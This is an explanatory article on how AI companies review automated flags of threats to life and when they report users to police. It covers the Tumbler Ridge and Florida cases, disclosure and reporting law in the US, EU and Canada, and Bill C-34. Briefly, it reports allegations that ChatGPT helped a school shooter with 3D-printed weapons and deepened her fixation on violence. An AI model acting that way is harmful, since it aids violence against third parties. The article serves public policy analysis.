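# Human review of AI-flagged threats to life: thresholds, proportionality, disclosure and logging

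## How an automated flag can lead to a police visit

Companies, schools and other organisations use software to look for signs that someone may be about to kill or seriously injure themselves or another person. When the software finds such a sign, it marks the message, account or image with a *flag*. Usually a member of staff then reads the flagged material in context and decides what to do, which is called *human review*. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, help the user, contact a relative or tell the police. The practice is older than AI chatbots, but chatbots have made it publicly controversial because people write things to them that they would hardly say to anyone else. The two cases that drew the most attention to it involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, whose reviews ended in opposite decisions.

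### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations, and human reviewers examined them. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees looked at the messages and disagreed about what to do. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted OpenAI to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for involving police. The company's leadership decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

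A spokeswoman later said that a report would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". *Imminence* is how soon the feared harm would come. *Credibility* is how far the known facts support the belief that the person intends the harm and could carry it out. OpenAI also worried about acting too readily, because officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and the family, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

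On 10 February 2026 the owner of the account, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured. After the attack, OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police what it knew about her use of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal made the June decision public about ten days later.

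In a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that the company had flagged, reviewed and banned the June account and decided not to refer it. She added that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. She also wrote that the company would report the June account today under its revised criteria.

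Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on parts of the chat history, reports that the attacker moved to the second account soon after the ban and kept discussing violence there until February 2026. If so, the ban may have made her harder to detect, because the second account started without the history that had caught the reviewers' attention on the first.

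It is unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, an opinion column in Diario Las Américas, points out that the police returned those guns when their lawful owner claimed them, and that the police had never held the main weapons used in the attack. The column argues against wider reporting and selects its facts accordingly, but those facts still cast doubt on the idea that one call would have been enough. However, a report would have told officers that someone in a household they kept visiting was writing about shootings, which they apparently did not know.

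There was also a good deal that OpenAI's reviewers could not see. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State whom prosecutors accuse of giving the attacker advice and money, in daily messages on the chat platform Discord, during the last six months before the shooting. The accused has pleaded not guilty. By the prosecutors' dates, the alleged help began after OpenAI had banned the first account. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers recommended a report and the leadership refused. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general urged the next government to continue the suit.

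### The Florida "diary"

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. At about one o'clock the next morning, another message from the same account mentioned a last chance and a new gun, according to the arrest report as described in Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. Anthropic's software flagged the statements, which went to a human review team because of their severity. The team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and an intelligence detective then took over the case.

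*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) takes that sequence from press accounts of the arrest report. Anthropic has made no known public comment, so the only account of the company's actions is, in effect, the investigators' description. It is not known how many people at Anthropic read the messages, how long they took or how much of the conversation they handed over.

Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, found a felony charge dated 30 September in the court records, under Florida Statute 836.10. The statute makes it a second-degree felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* notes that the threat must also take a form that another person may view. This condition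 is hard to apply to a message to a chatbot, because normally only the company's reviewers would ever read it, and it is for the court to decide whether that is enough.

Sheriff Carmine Marceno told a local station that the woman later said she uses AI like a "diary". She denied that she meant to attack anyone, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish account of the case. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November 2026. She stands accused, but no outlet appears to have reported the outcome of that hearing or a conviction.

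Tumbler Ridge can mostly be described as a failure, specifically a *false negative*, which is a dangerous case that the software did not flag, or that it flagged and the reviewers dismissed. The software flagged this case, and the reviewers took it seriously enough to impose a ban, but the company dismissed the possibility of danger to others.

The Florida case is harder to classify. A *false positive* is a flag, alert or referral about someone who was not going to cause the harm, and once deputies have visited her, nobody can observe what she would otherwise have done. A conviction would not settle the question either, because the offence is making the threat, and she could be guilty of that without ever having intended to go near the building.

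### The five stages

Both conversations entered the same process, which *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides into five stages. At each stage, someone or something new receives the user's words or uses them for a new purpose.

| Stage | Who or what receives the information | What it consists of | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
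| Conversation | The AI model, which the company operates | Thoughts, feelings, questions | To produce a reply |
| Detection | Automated detection software | The same conversation | To find danger or breaches of the rules |
| Review | The company's review staff | The flagged conversation | To decide whether to tell the authorities |
| Referral | Police or another state authority | All or part of the conversation, with account information | To prevent harm |
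| Later use | Prosecutors and courts | The records that police received | To punish |

No row looks like a large step from the one above it, but by the last row, the words a person typed to get an answer are in a criminal file.

The fullest public description of such a pipeline from a chatbot company is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, two months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. It is the running example here. Because it is OpenAI's account of its own procedures, it describes how the company intends the process to work, and gives much less information about how it works when something goes wrong.

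**Conversation.** At this stage only the user and the model are involved, and OpenAI's safeguards don't require staff to read the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions that would help someone commit violence, while still answering historical or educational questions, and to point people in distress towards crisis lines or people they trust. In October 2026 it also announced plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

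**Detection.** OpenAI's detection tools include classifiers (models that sort content into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. These tools look at behaviour as well as content. People set how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it. In her letter to the Canadian minister, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess those settings for violence.

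**Review.** At this stage, a person reads what the user wrote for the first time. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a signal but miss intent or nuance. They work within secure systems and have limited access to user information. They may dismiss the flag, give it low priority or find a breach of the rules. If they find a breach, OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately, along with any other accounts the same person holds. The user can appeal.

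If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, the reviewers pass it to more specialised colleagues, who investigate it in more depth using structured criteria. This step is called *escalation*, and it stays inside the company. OpenAI escalates only a limited subset of cases.

Reviewers consider both whether the user broke the company's rules and whether somebody is in danger. The answers can differ. In June 2025, OpenAI found a breach serious enough for a ban but no danger serious enough to report to the police. In principle, a person can also reveal an intention to hurt someone without asking ChatGPT for anything the rules forbid.

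OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the June 2025 decision, is the public description closest to it in time. It describes a small team, trained on OpenAI's usage policies, that could ban accounts and could report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others to law enforcement. By April 2026 OpenAI had mental-health and behavioural experts helping with the difficult cases.

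A **referral** happens when an organisation tells police or another state authority about a user on its own initiative. OpenAI makes one when it judges that a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Another Florida case gives an unusually clear picture of what police then receive. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of his messages.

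The file contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. The officer who read it therefore could not see whether the chatbot had calmed the man down, egged him on or prompted any of the detail. The officer judged that the messages went beyond venting and looked like rehearsal and planning.

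In that case, the police visited the woman first to find out whether she was safe, which is one form of *welfare check*. She described persistent calls and messages after the break-up and had kept screenshots of many of them. This evidence came from outside the chat, and no reviewer at OpenAI could have gathered it. The police arrested the man that month.

The man pleaded guilty in August 2026 to three felony charges, including making written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction on his record. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). Messages first used to protect a woman's life were now being used to decide the man's punishment.

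A referral does not always lead to an arrest or a charge. Tom's Hardware describes two cases from August 2026. In San Francisco, a Claude user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who made no arrest, and prosecutors brought no charge. In San Antonio, police acting on a tip from the FBI arrested a 22-year-old over questions to an Anthropic chatbot about shooting at a nearby primary school.

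OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell whether referrals have risen. Nor can we tell how many led to a visit, an arrest or nothing, because OpenAI gave no breakdown. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

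Bans are far more common. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation, and violence may account for a tiny part of it.

### Referrals, alerts and emergency requests

In a referral, the company finds the conversation using its own criteria and decides on its own to tell the authorities. News stories tend to group referrals with all other cases in which a company "gives chats to the police".

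An *alert* also starts with the company but goes to a parent, a contact the user has chosen, or a crisis service. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's. If its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, it may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. The parents receive only what they need to support the teenager's safety and have no access to the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact in a similar way.

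Alerts matter most when the user is the person at risk. In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, and the April 2026 description likewise mentions notifying law enforcement only about harm to others. An alert can still lead to a police visit if a frightened parent calls the police.

In an *emergency request*, police who already suspect that a life is at risk ask a company for user data without a warrant. On 2 November 2026 the sheriff of Miami-Dade County received emails that threatened her and mentioned bombing a school. Her detectives sent Google an emergency request and received subscriber records and internet connection logs, which led them to a phone and a hotel. Agents were at the hotel by ten that evening, according to CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz*.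 The suspect has pleaded not guilty. The detectives already had the threatening words and needed to know who had written them, whereas in a referral the company supplies both the words and the information about the user.

A company can refuse an emergency request. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026.

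Statistics of this kind leave out referrals. Anthropic reported zero emergency requests from law enforcement for the second half of 2025, but Tom's Hardware notes that the report does not count the cases Anthropic passes on at its own initiative. Users therefore cannot tell from the zero how often the company went to the police unasked.

### The same sequence outside chatbots

Social networks built similar pipelines before chatbots were common. Their software scans posts for threats and signs of suicide, and other users also send in reports. Cheon and colleagues stress that people write posts for others to read, whereas a message to a chatbot has no human addressee. They also cite Marks's 2019 warning that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police or needless involuntary hospitalisation for the people it is meant to help.

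School monitoring software scans what pupils write, search for and store on school accounts or devices. The person who reads a flag may be a counsellor or head teacher who knows the child. They have context that a reviewer at a chatbot company lacks, but they also have daily authority over the pupil.

The first stage does not apply to gun-detecting cameras because there is no conversation. Software marks a shape in a video frame that resembles a firearm, and a person checks the image before or while the school or the police respond. The reviewer has to identify an object rather than interpret intent or read a history, and may have very little time if it is a gun.

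## When the law permits a report and when it requires one

A permission to disclose lets an organisation share information that it would otherwise have to keep private. A duty to report requires the organisation to share it, and one that doesn't can face a penalty or a lawsuit. Arguments about chatbots often confuse the two. When OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, American law probably allowed it to report the account, but no statute clearly required it to. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether the law should require companies in that position to report.

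### Permissions to disclose

The permission that matters most to American technology companies is in the Stored Communications Act, a federal law of 1986 that bars certain communications providers from giving away the contents of their customers' messages. Under its emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), a provider may disclose contents if all of these conditions hold:

- The recipient is a governmental entity. A relative or the person under threat does not count.
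- The provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency. The belief can turn out to be wrong.
- The emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury to any person, and that person can be the user.
- In the provider's view, the emergency requires disclosure without delay.
- The communications relate to the emergency.

A parallel exception, § 2702(c)(4), covers account records such as a name or an internet address.

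The exception does not contain the word "imminent". Congress's 2001 version required a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger, but an amendment the following year removed that word and required only a good-faith belief. OpenAI therefore set its own, somewhat stricter standard by requiring a credible and imminent risk, although a danger months away would hardly require disclosure "without delay".

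The Act defines governmental entities as agencies of the United States, its states and their subdivisions, which excludes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). On a literal reading, OpenAI could have sent the messages in a case like Tumbler Ridge to the FBI, which could have passed them on, but not straight to the RCMP. The same reading would have let OpenAI give the RCMP the user's name, because the Act lets providers share account records with anyone who is not a governmental entity.

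All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, and it may not. Congress wrote it for two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets users send and receive messages, as email does. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for its customers. A chatbot company keeps its users' messages, much as an email provider does, but those messages go to the company's own model rather than through the company to another person.

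A chatbot also looks like a remote computing service, since the model processes whatever the user submits. However, the Act's protection for such services does not apply if the provider may read the contents for purposes beyond storage and processing, and chatbot companies usually reserve the right to read conversations for safety. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the emergency exception only as a benchmark for judging company policies. They cite Christakis (2026), who observes that companies make these decisions privately and at scale under a framework built for email.

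Whether the Act covers chatbots matters less in a true emergency. If it does, its exception permits a report to American authorities, and if it doesn't, the Act doesn't prohibit one. The question matters most for users whose conversations are disturbing but not dangerous. Without the Act, they depend on the company's privacy policy, state law and general consumer protection.

In the United States, the privacy regulations under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, bind health insurers, most hospitals, doctors and therapists, and the contractors who handle patient data for them. Under 45 C.F.R. § 164.512(j), they may disclose a patient's information if they believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat" to a person or the public. The recipient must be reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat,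 and may be the person threatened.

HIPAA allows a therapist to warn a threatened spouse, but only if the threat meets an express test of imminence. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception would not let an email company give that warning. HIPAA normally does not protect someone who confides the same threat to a general-purpose chatbot, because the company behind it is neither a healthcare provider nor a contractor for one.

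The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for every use of personal data, so the software scan, the human review and the call to the police each need one. Article 6(1)(d) provides one when processing is necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the user or another person. When the life at stake is someone else's, Recital 46, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, in principle limits this basis to cases where no other basis plainly applies. If the data concern health, as many conversations about suicide do, the vital-interests exception in Article 9 applies only if the user is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

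Vital interests are therefore well suited to telling an ambulance service about a user who has taken an overdose and stopped replying, but poorly suited to routine scanning of everybody's messages. For a threat against someone else, a company's "legitimate interests" are a more natural basis, and under recital 50 they include telling the authorities about possible criminal acts.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security (section 7(3)(e)). Unusually, if the individual whom the information is about is alive, the organisation must then inform that individual of the disclosure in writing without delay.

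Informing the person promptly gives an innocent user the chance to object or correct a mistake, but somebody planning an attack might also learn about the report before the police have finished acting on it. An organisation can avoid this problem by using section 7(3)(d), which does not require prompt notice. That paragraph lets the organisation approach a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law, including one that is about to happen.

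### Duties to report

The best-known duty to act on a threat comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, and two months later he killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed the parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, who had been killed by a patient, to sue his therapists. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This is a duty to protect, and calling the police, as the psychologist in the case had done,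 may not be enough to meet it.

American law generally does not require one person to control another's behaviour or to warn possible victims. In *Tarasoff*, the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Anyone who wants to extend *Tarasoff* to chatbots has to explain why a company has a comparable relationship with a user it has never met, who is one of many millions.

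California's legislature later narrowed the duty. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, so a therapist is no longer liable for merely missing the warning signs. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has discharged the duty. Other states have their own versions, and some permit therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

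American technology companies already have one firm duty to report, which covers child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $1 million for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material.

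The duty to report child sexual abuse images is much easier to apply than a duty to report threats would be. Such an image is evidence of a crime that has already happened, and possessing it is illegal, so the provider doesn't have to predict anything. As Cheon and colleagues note, the duty doesn't depend on whether harm is imminent. A violent message to a chatbot is usually lawful, and it matters mainly as a clue to what its writer may do next.

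The European Union goes further by requiring hosting services to report some threats. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, covers criminal offences that involve a threat to someone's life or safety. When a service becomes aware of information that gives rise to a suspicion that such an offence has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. Suspicion is a lower bar than OpenAI's published test, but the article covers only criminal offences, so it would not normally apply to a user who is at risk of suicide. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store.

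This applies to ChatGPT or Claude only if they count as hosting services. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request, and does not mention chatbots. Chatbot companies do store conversations, uploaded files and shared links, and users return to old chats much as they return to saved documents. The argument against calling this hosting is that users come for the answers, the model produces those answers, and the storage is incidental. The case for hosting looks stronger for the user's saved messages than for the model's replies, and a threat would appear in the user's messages.

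A separate EU law, the AI Act, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including rules on logs. A chatbot company's monitoring of its own service does not appear to be among the high-risk uses in Annex III. The closest entries cover AI used by or for the police to assess a person's risk of offending, and AI that sorts emergency calls or prioritises the dispatch of emergency services. The education entry covers software that watches for forbidden behaviour during tests, which most school safety monitoring does not do.

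The answer could change if the police commissioned the monitoring, or if they used AI to rank incoming referrals and decide which home to visit first. Even then, the high-risk duties for these uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them from August 2026. Article 5 already prohibits AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A flag on an explicit threat relies on more than that, though a system that scored users by temperament might not.

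### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canada's federal government introduced the Safe Social Media Act. As introduced, the bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would set rules specifically for chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, if they have enough users or the government designates them. It contains no outright duty to call the police.

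Section 51, the crisis protocol, applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm to someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and offers contact with a human being. This would connect the user with help without sending the conversation to anyone. The law firm DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), says the protocol is almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

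Section 17 would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when and how a company should notify the RCMP and what information it should provide. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. As in the Digital Services Act, suspicion is enough, and the section does not mention imminence. The guidelines would be advice with no penalty attached, but a lawyer suing a company after an attack would surely cite them as evidence of what a reasonable company does.

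Section 58 would require companies to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", they use for police referrals, and how many referrals they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. DLA Piper reads this as a requirement to disclose policies and numbers rather than a duty to report incidents. However, section 52 would let the government add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to harm someone. This power looks broad enough for a later government to add a reporting duty without returning to Parliament, although the bill does not say so explicitly.

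Under section 12 of Bill C-34, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for "harmful content". Critics doubt that this offers much protection. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that campaigns against the bill, argues in the Epoch Times that a company can't interrupt every conversation about suicide or violence unless it monitors all of them (*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*).

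The bill's definitions support Neilson to some extent. "Harmful content" covers seven categories, such as content that incites violence. An adult's confession of suicidal thoughts falls under none of them, so section 12 does not obviously limit what a company must do to detect it. Still, the chatbot already processes each message to answer it, and could recognise a crisis without any employee reading the conversation. Section 51 requires companies to direct the user to crisis services, so Neilson also goes too far when he describes it as requiring them to refer conversations there.

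The bill is not law and is unlikely to take effect soon. It is before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, and after any amendments the bill must pass through both the House and the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

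The Commission that would write the police guidelines does not exist yet. Geist quotes an opposition MP who told the House that, by the government's estimates, appointing the regulator and getting rules or guidance from it would take 12 to 18 months or more. Until then, companies would keep using their own criteria.

### Should AI companies have a duty to report?

The argument for a duty begins with what the company knows. A therapist who had learned from a patient what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025 might have been legally required to act. Lior (2026), as summarised by Cheon and colleagues, suggests that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff* and dependent on the facts of each case.

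The first lawsuits from families of Tumbler Ridge victims, described in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, allege that OpenAI kept quiet because one warning would have set a precedent. According to the lawsuits, the company would then have needed a whole team to report its own users, and the public would have learned how often its staff saw users as threats to life. No court has tested that claim, but the concern about incentives doesn't depend on it. If reporting is purely voluntary, the decision belongs to a company that a report could embarrass, even though most of the harm from silence falls on strangers.

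A *Tarasoff*-style duty might still have made no difference in this case. California's version requires a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI said the June messages did not show a credible and imminent risk, while the families allege that its investigators saw a credible threat against real people. If the messages described shootings without pointing to a person or a school, a duty as narrow as the therapist's would probably not have applied. A duty broad enough to cover such messages would also cover those of many people who write about violence without planning any.

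Before the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, politicians discussed extending an older online-harms bill to chatbots. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, warned against this, arguing that it would mean dismantling the older bill's privacy safeguards. That bill dealt with posts that could spread to a large audience, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content. In his view, a chatbot message, which has no such audience, is hard to distinguish from a search query, a text message or an email, and few people would accept companies having to monitor those for the police.

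Geist also expected companies to report too much. In 2021 the Canadian government proposed proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police, but backed away from the idea after critics warned that companies would report lawful speech to be safe. Geist wanted the government to start instead with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

Bill C-34 follows part of this advice by keeping the rule against compulsory searches and relying heavily on disclosure. Its exemption for private messages, though, covers social media and other online services but not chatbots, the service Geist thought most like private messaging.

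His prediction about over-reporting is partly testable, because the American duty to report child abuse material has existed for years. Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed people at platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement about how that system works. They found that police were overwhelmed by the number of reports and had even more trouble deciding which to pursue first. Two reports could each show a person uploading a single image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of the uploaders was also abusing a child. Many reports lacked information that would have helped officers choose.

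This is fair support for Geist's worry. The law penalises a provider for failing to report and largely shields it from liability when it does report, so a cautious company reports even doubtful cases. A duty to report threats would probably produce worse reports, because software can recognise a known abuse image by its digital fingerprint but has no equivalent way to recognise a sincere intention to kill.

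The evidence has limits, though. NCMEC receives tens of millions of reports a year, while OpenAI made a little over 200 police referrals in a quarter. Threat referrals could grow a hundredfold and still be a tiny fraction of NCMEC's volume. The reporting duty alone also didn't create the overload, since companies find much of the material through voluntary scanning. The study is more useful for designing a reporting duty than for rejecting every version of one. Bill C-34's plan for guidelines on what a report to the RCMP should contain addresses one of the defects the study identified.

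The most important choice in drafting such a duty is what a company must know before the duty applies. Under a rule based on actual knowledge, like § 2258A, a company would have to report only what its reviewers had already found and judged serious. That adds little surveillance, but it gives the company an incentive to review less. A rule based on what the company should have known, as in the original *Tarasoff* judgment, removes that incentive and creates strong pressure to read more. Geist's objection is much stronger against this second kind of rule.

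Compulsory searches could also make evidence harder to use in American courts. The Fourth Amendment, which restrains searches by the state, generally does not apply to a company that scans its service by choice. If a law forced the company to search, a defendant could argue that it acted as an agent of the government and that the evidence should be thrown out.

De Mello Barreto (2025) proposes safeguards for any legal duty to monitor and report, including independent oversight and limits on how much data companies hand over and how it is later used. These safeguards would reduce the harm from a mistaken report, but they would not help a company decide whether a user intends to carry out a threat.

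### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A court could create a duty before any legislature does, as the California Supreme Court did for therapists. On 29 April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of five people killed and two injured in the attack.

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI was negligent in failing to warn the police and that ChatGPT is a defective product. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), one complaint alleges that the chatbot deepened the attacker's fixation on violence, and that this was the predictable result of letting it discuss violence with users. The product claim could succeed even if the court finds that OpenAI had no duty to report anyone.

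On 2 September, students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the RCMP. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that it was "absolutely false" that the team's head had taken part in the original decision, and denied that political or public-relations considerations had played any role.

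OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company says the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. If this argument about where to hold the trial succeeds, an American court may never decide whether a chatbot company has to report a dangerous user.

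British Columbia does not want the cases moved there. It filed its own suit in federal court in California on 21 September over the decision not to call the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general said the same day that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history. Capriel (2026) reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* that by 9 November the province was arguing that its case must stay in California because the most important evidence, the chat logs and the records of the internal review, is in the United States. No court appears to have ruled yet on where the cases belong or on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

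OpenAI is in a separate dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who opened an investigation in June into how ChatGPT uses personal information and how its replies may influence behaviour. In September, the commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and its exchanges with the attacker. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

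The future of the province's own lawsuit also depends on a new Conservative premier, who was due to take office on 20 November. CityNews reports that the departing attorney general wants him to continue the case and keep pressing the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to address artificial intelligence.

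## What makes a threat serious, credible and imminent

American law lets a company report a user in an emergency, but the company largely sets its own threshold for how dangerous a case must look first. Most thresholds combine four elements: severity, an identifiable target, imminence and credibility. Severity is how bad the harm would be. An identifiable target is a person, group or place that the police could find and protect. Credibility depends on both intent and ability.

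Each element can appear without the other three, as these invented messages show.

| Invented message | Element present | Why the others are absent |
|---|---|---|
| "I wish I could kill thousands of people." | Severity | No date, no particular victims, no sign of a plan or the means |
| "Somebody's getting an egg thrown at them tonight." | Imminence | An egg does little damage, the victim could be anyone, and nothing shows that the writer means it |
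| "I've bought the spray paint and practised on my shed. One of these months I'll do a wall." | Credibility | Paint injures nobody, and the writer has chosen neither a day nor a wall |
| "One day I'd love to tip a drink over my brother-in-law." | Identifiable target | A mild, undated wish with no plan behind it |

Real messages are harder to judge because they usually combine two or three elements. "On Friday I'm going to shoot my manager" threatens severe harm and includes a date and a target, but its credibility depends on facts outside the message, such as whether the writer owns a gun or is drafting a screenplay.

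The elements also affect one another. A date and a place can make a threat more credible, because they suggest that the writer has thought about how to carry it out. Cheon and colleagues argue that a referral is more likely to prevent harm, and less likely to rest on speculation, when the risk is imminent and the target identifiable. They treat serious harm as essential. They say a company should normally also require imminence and an identifiable target, but may waive these conditions in narrow circumstances that it has announced in advance.

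Of six American AI companies whose published policies were collected in October 2026, only OpenAI confined referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety. This holds only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, which allows sharing with governments for broader reasons, such as protecting property. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to people or property, and its referral provisions do not mention imminence. None of the six required an identifiable target.

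### What threat assessment adds

Psychologists, police officers and others who work in threat assessment try to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence. They distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Someone who shouts "I'll kill you" in an argument has made a threat but may not pose one, while someone who quietly buys a gun and finds out when a building is busy may pose a serious threat without having threatened anybody.

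The attack at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 looks like the second kind. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the chat logs of the student accused of killing two people and injuring six, who has pleaded not guilty. In about the three hours before the attack, he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings. He also asked when the student union was busiest. None of the questions the magazine quotes is a threat.

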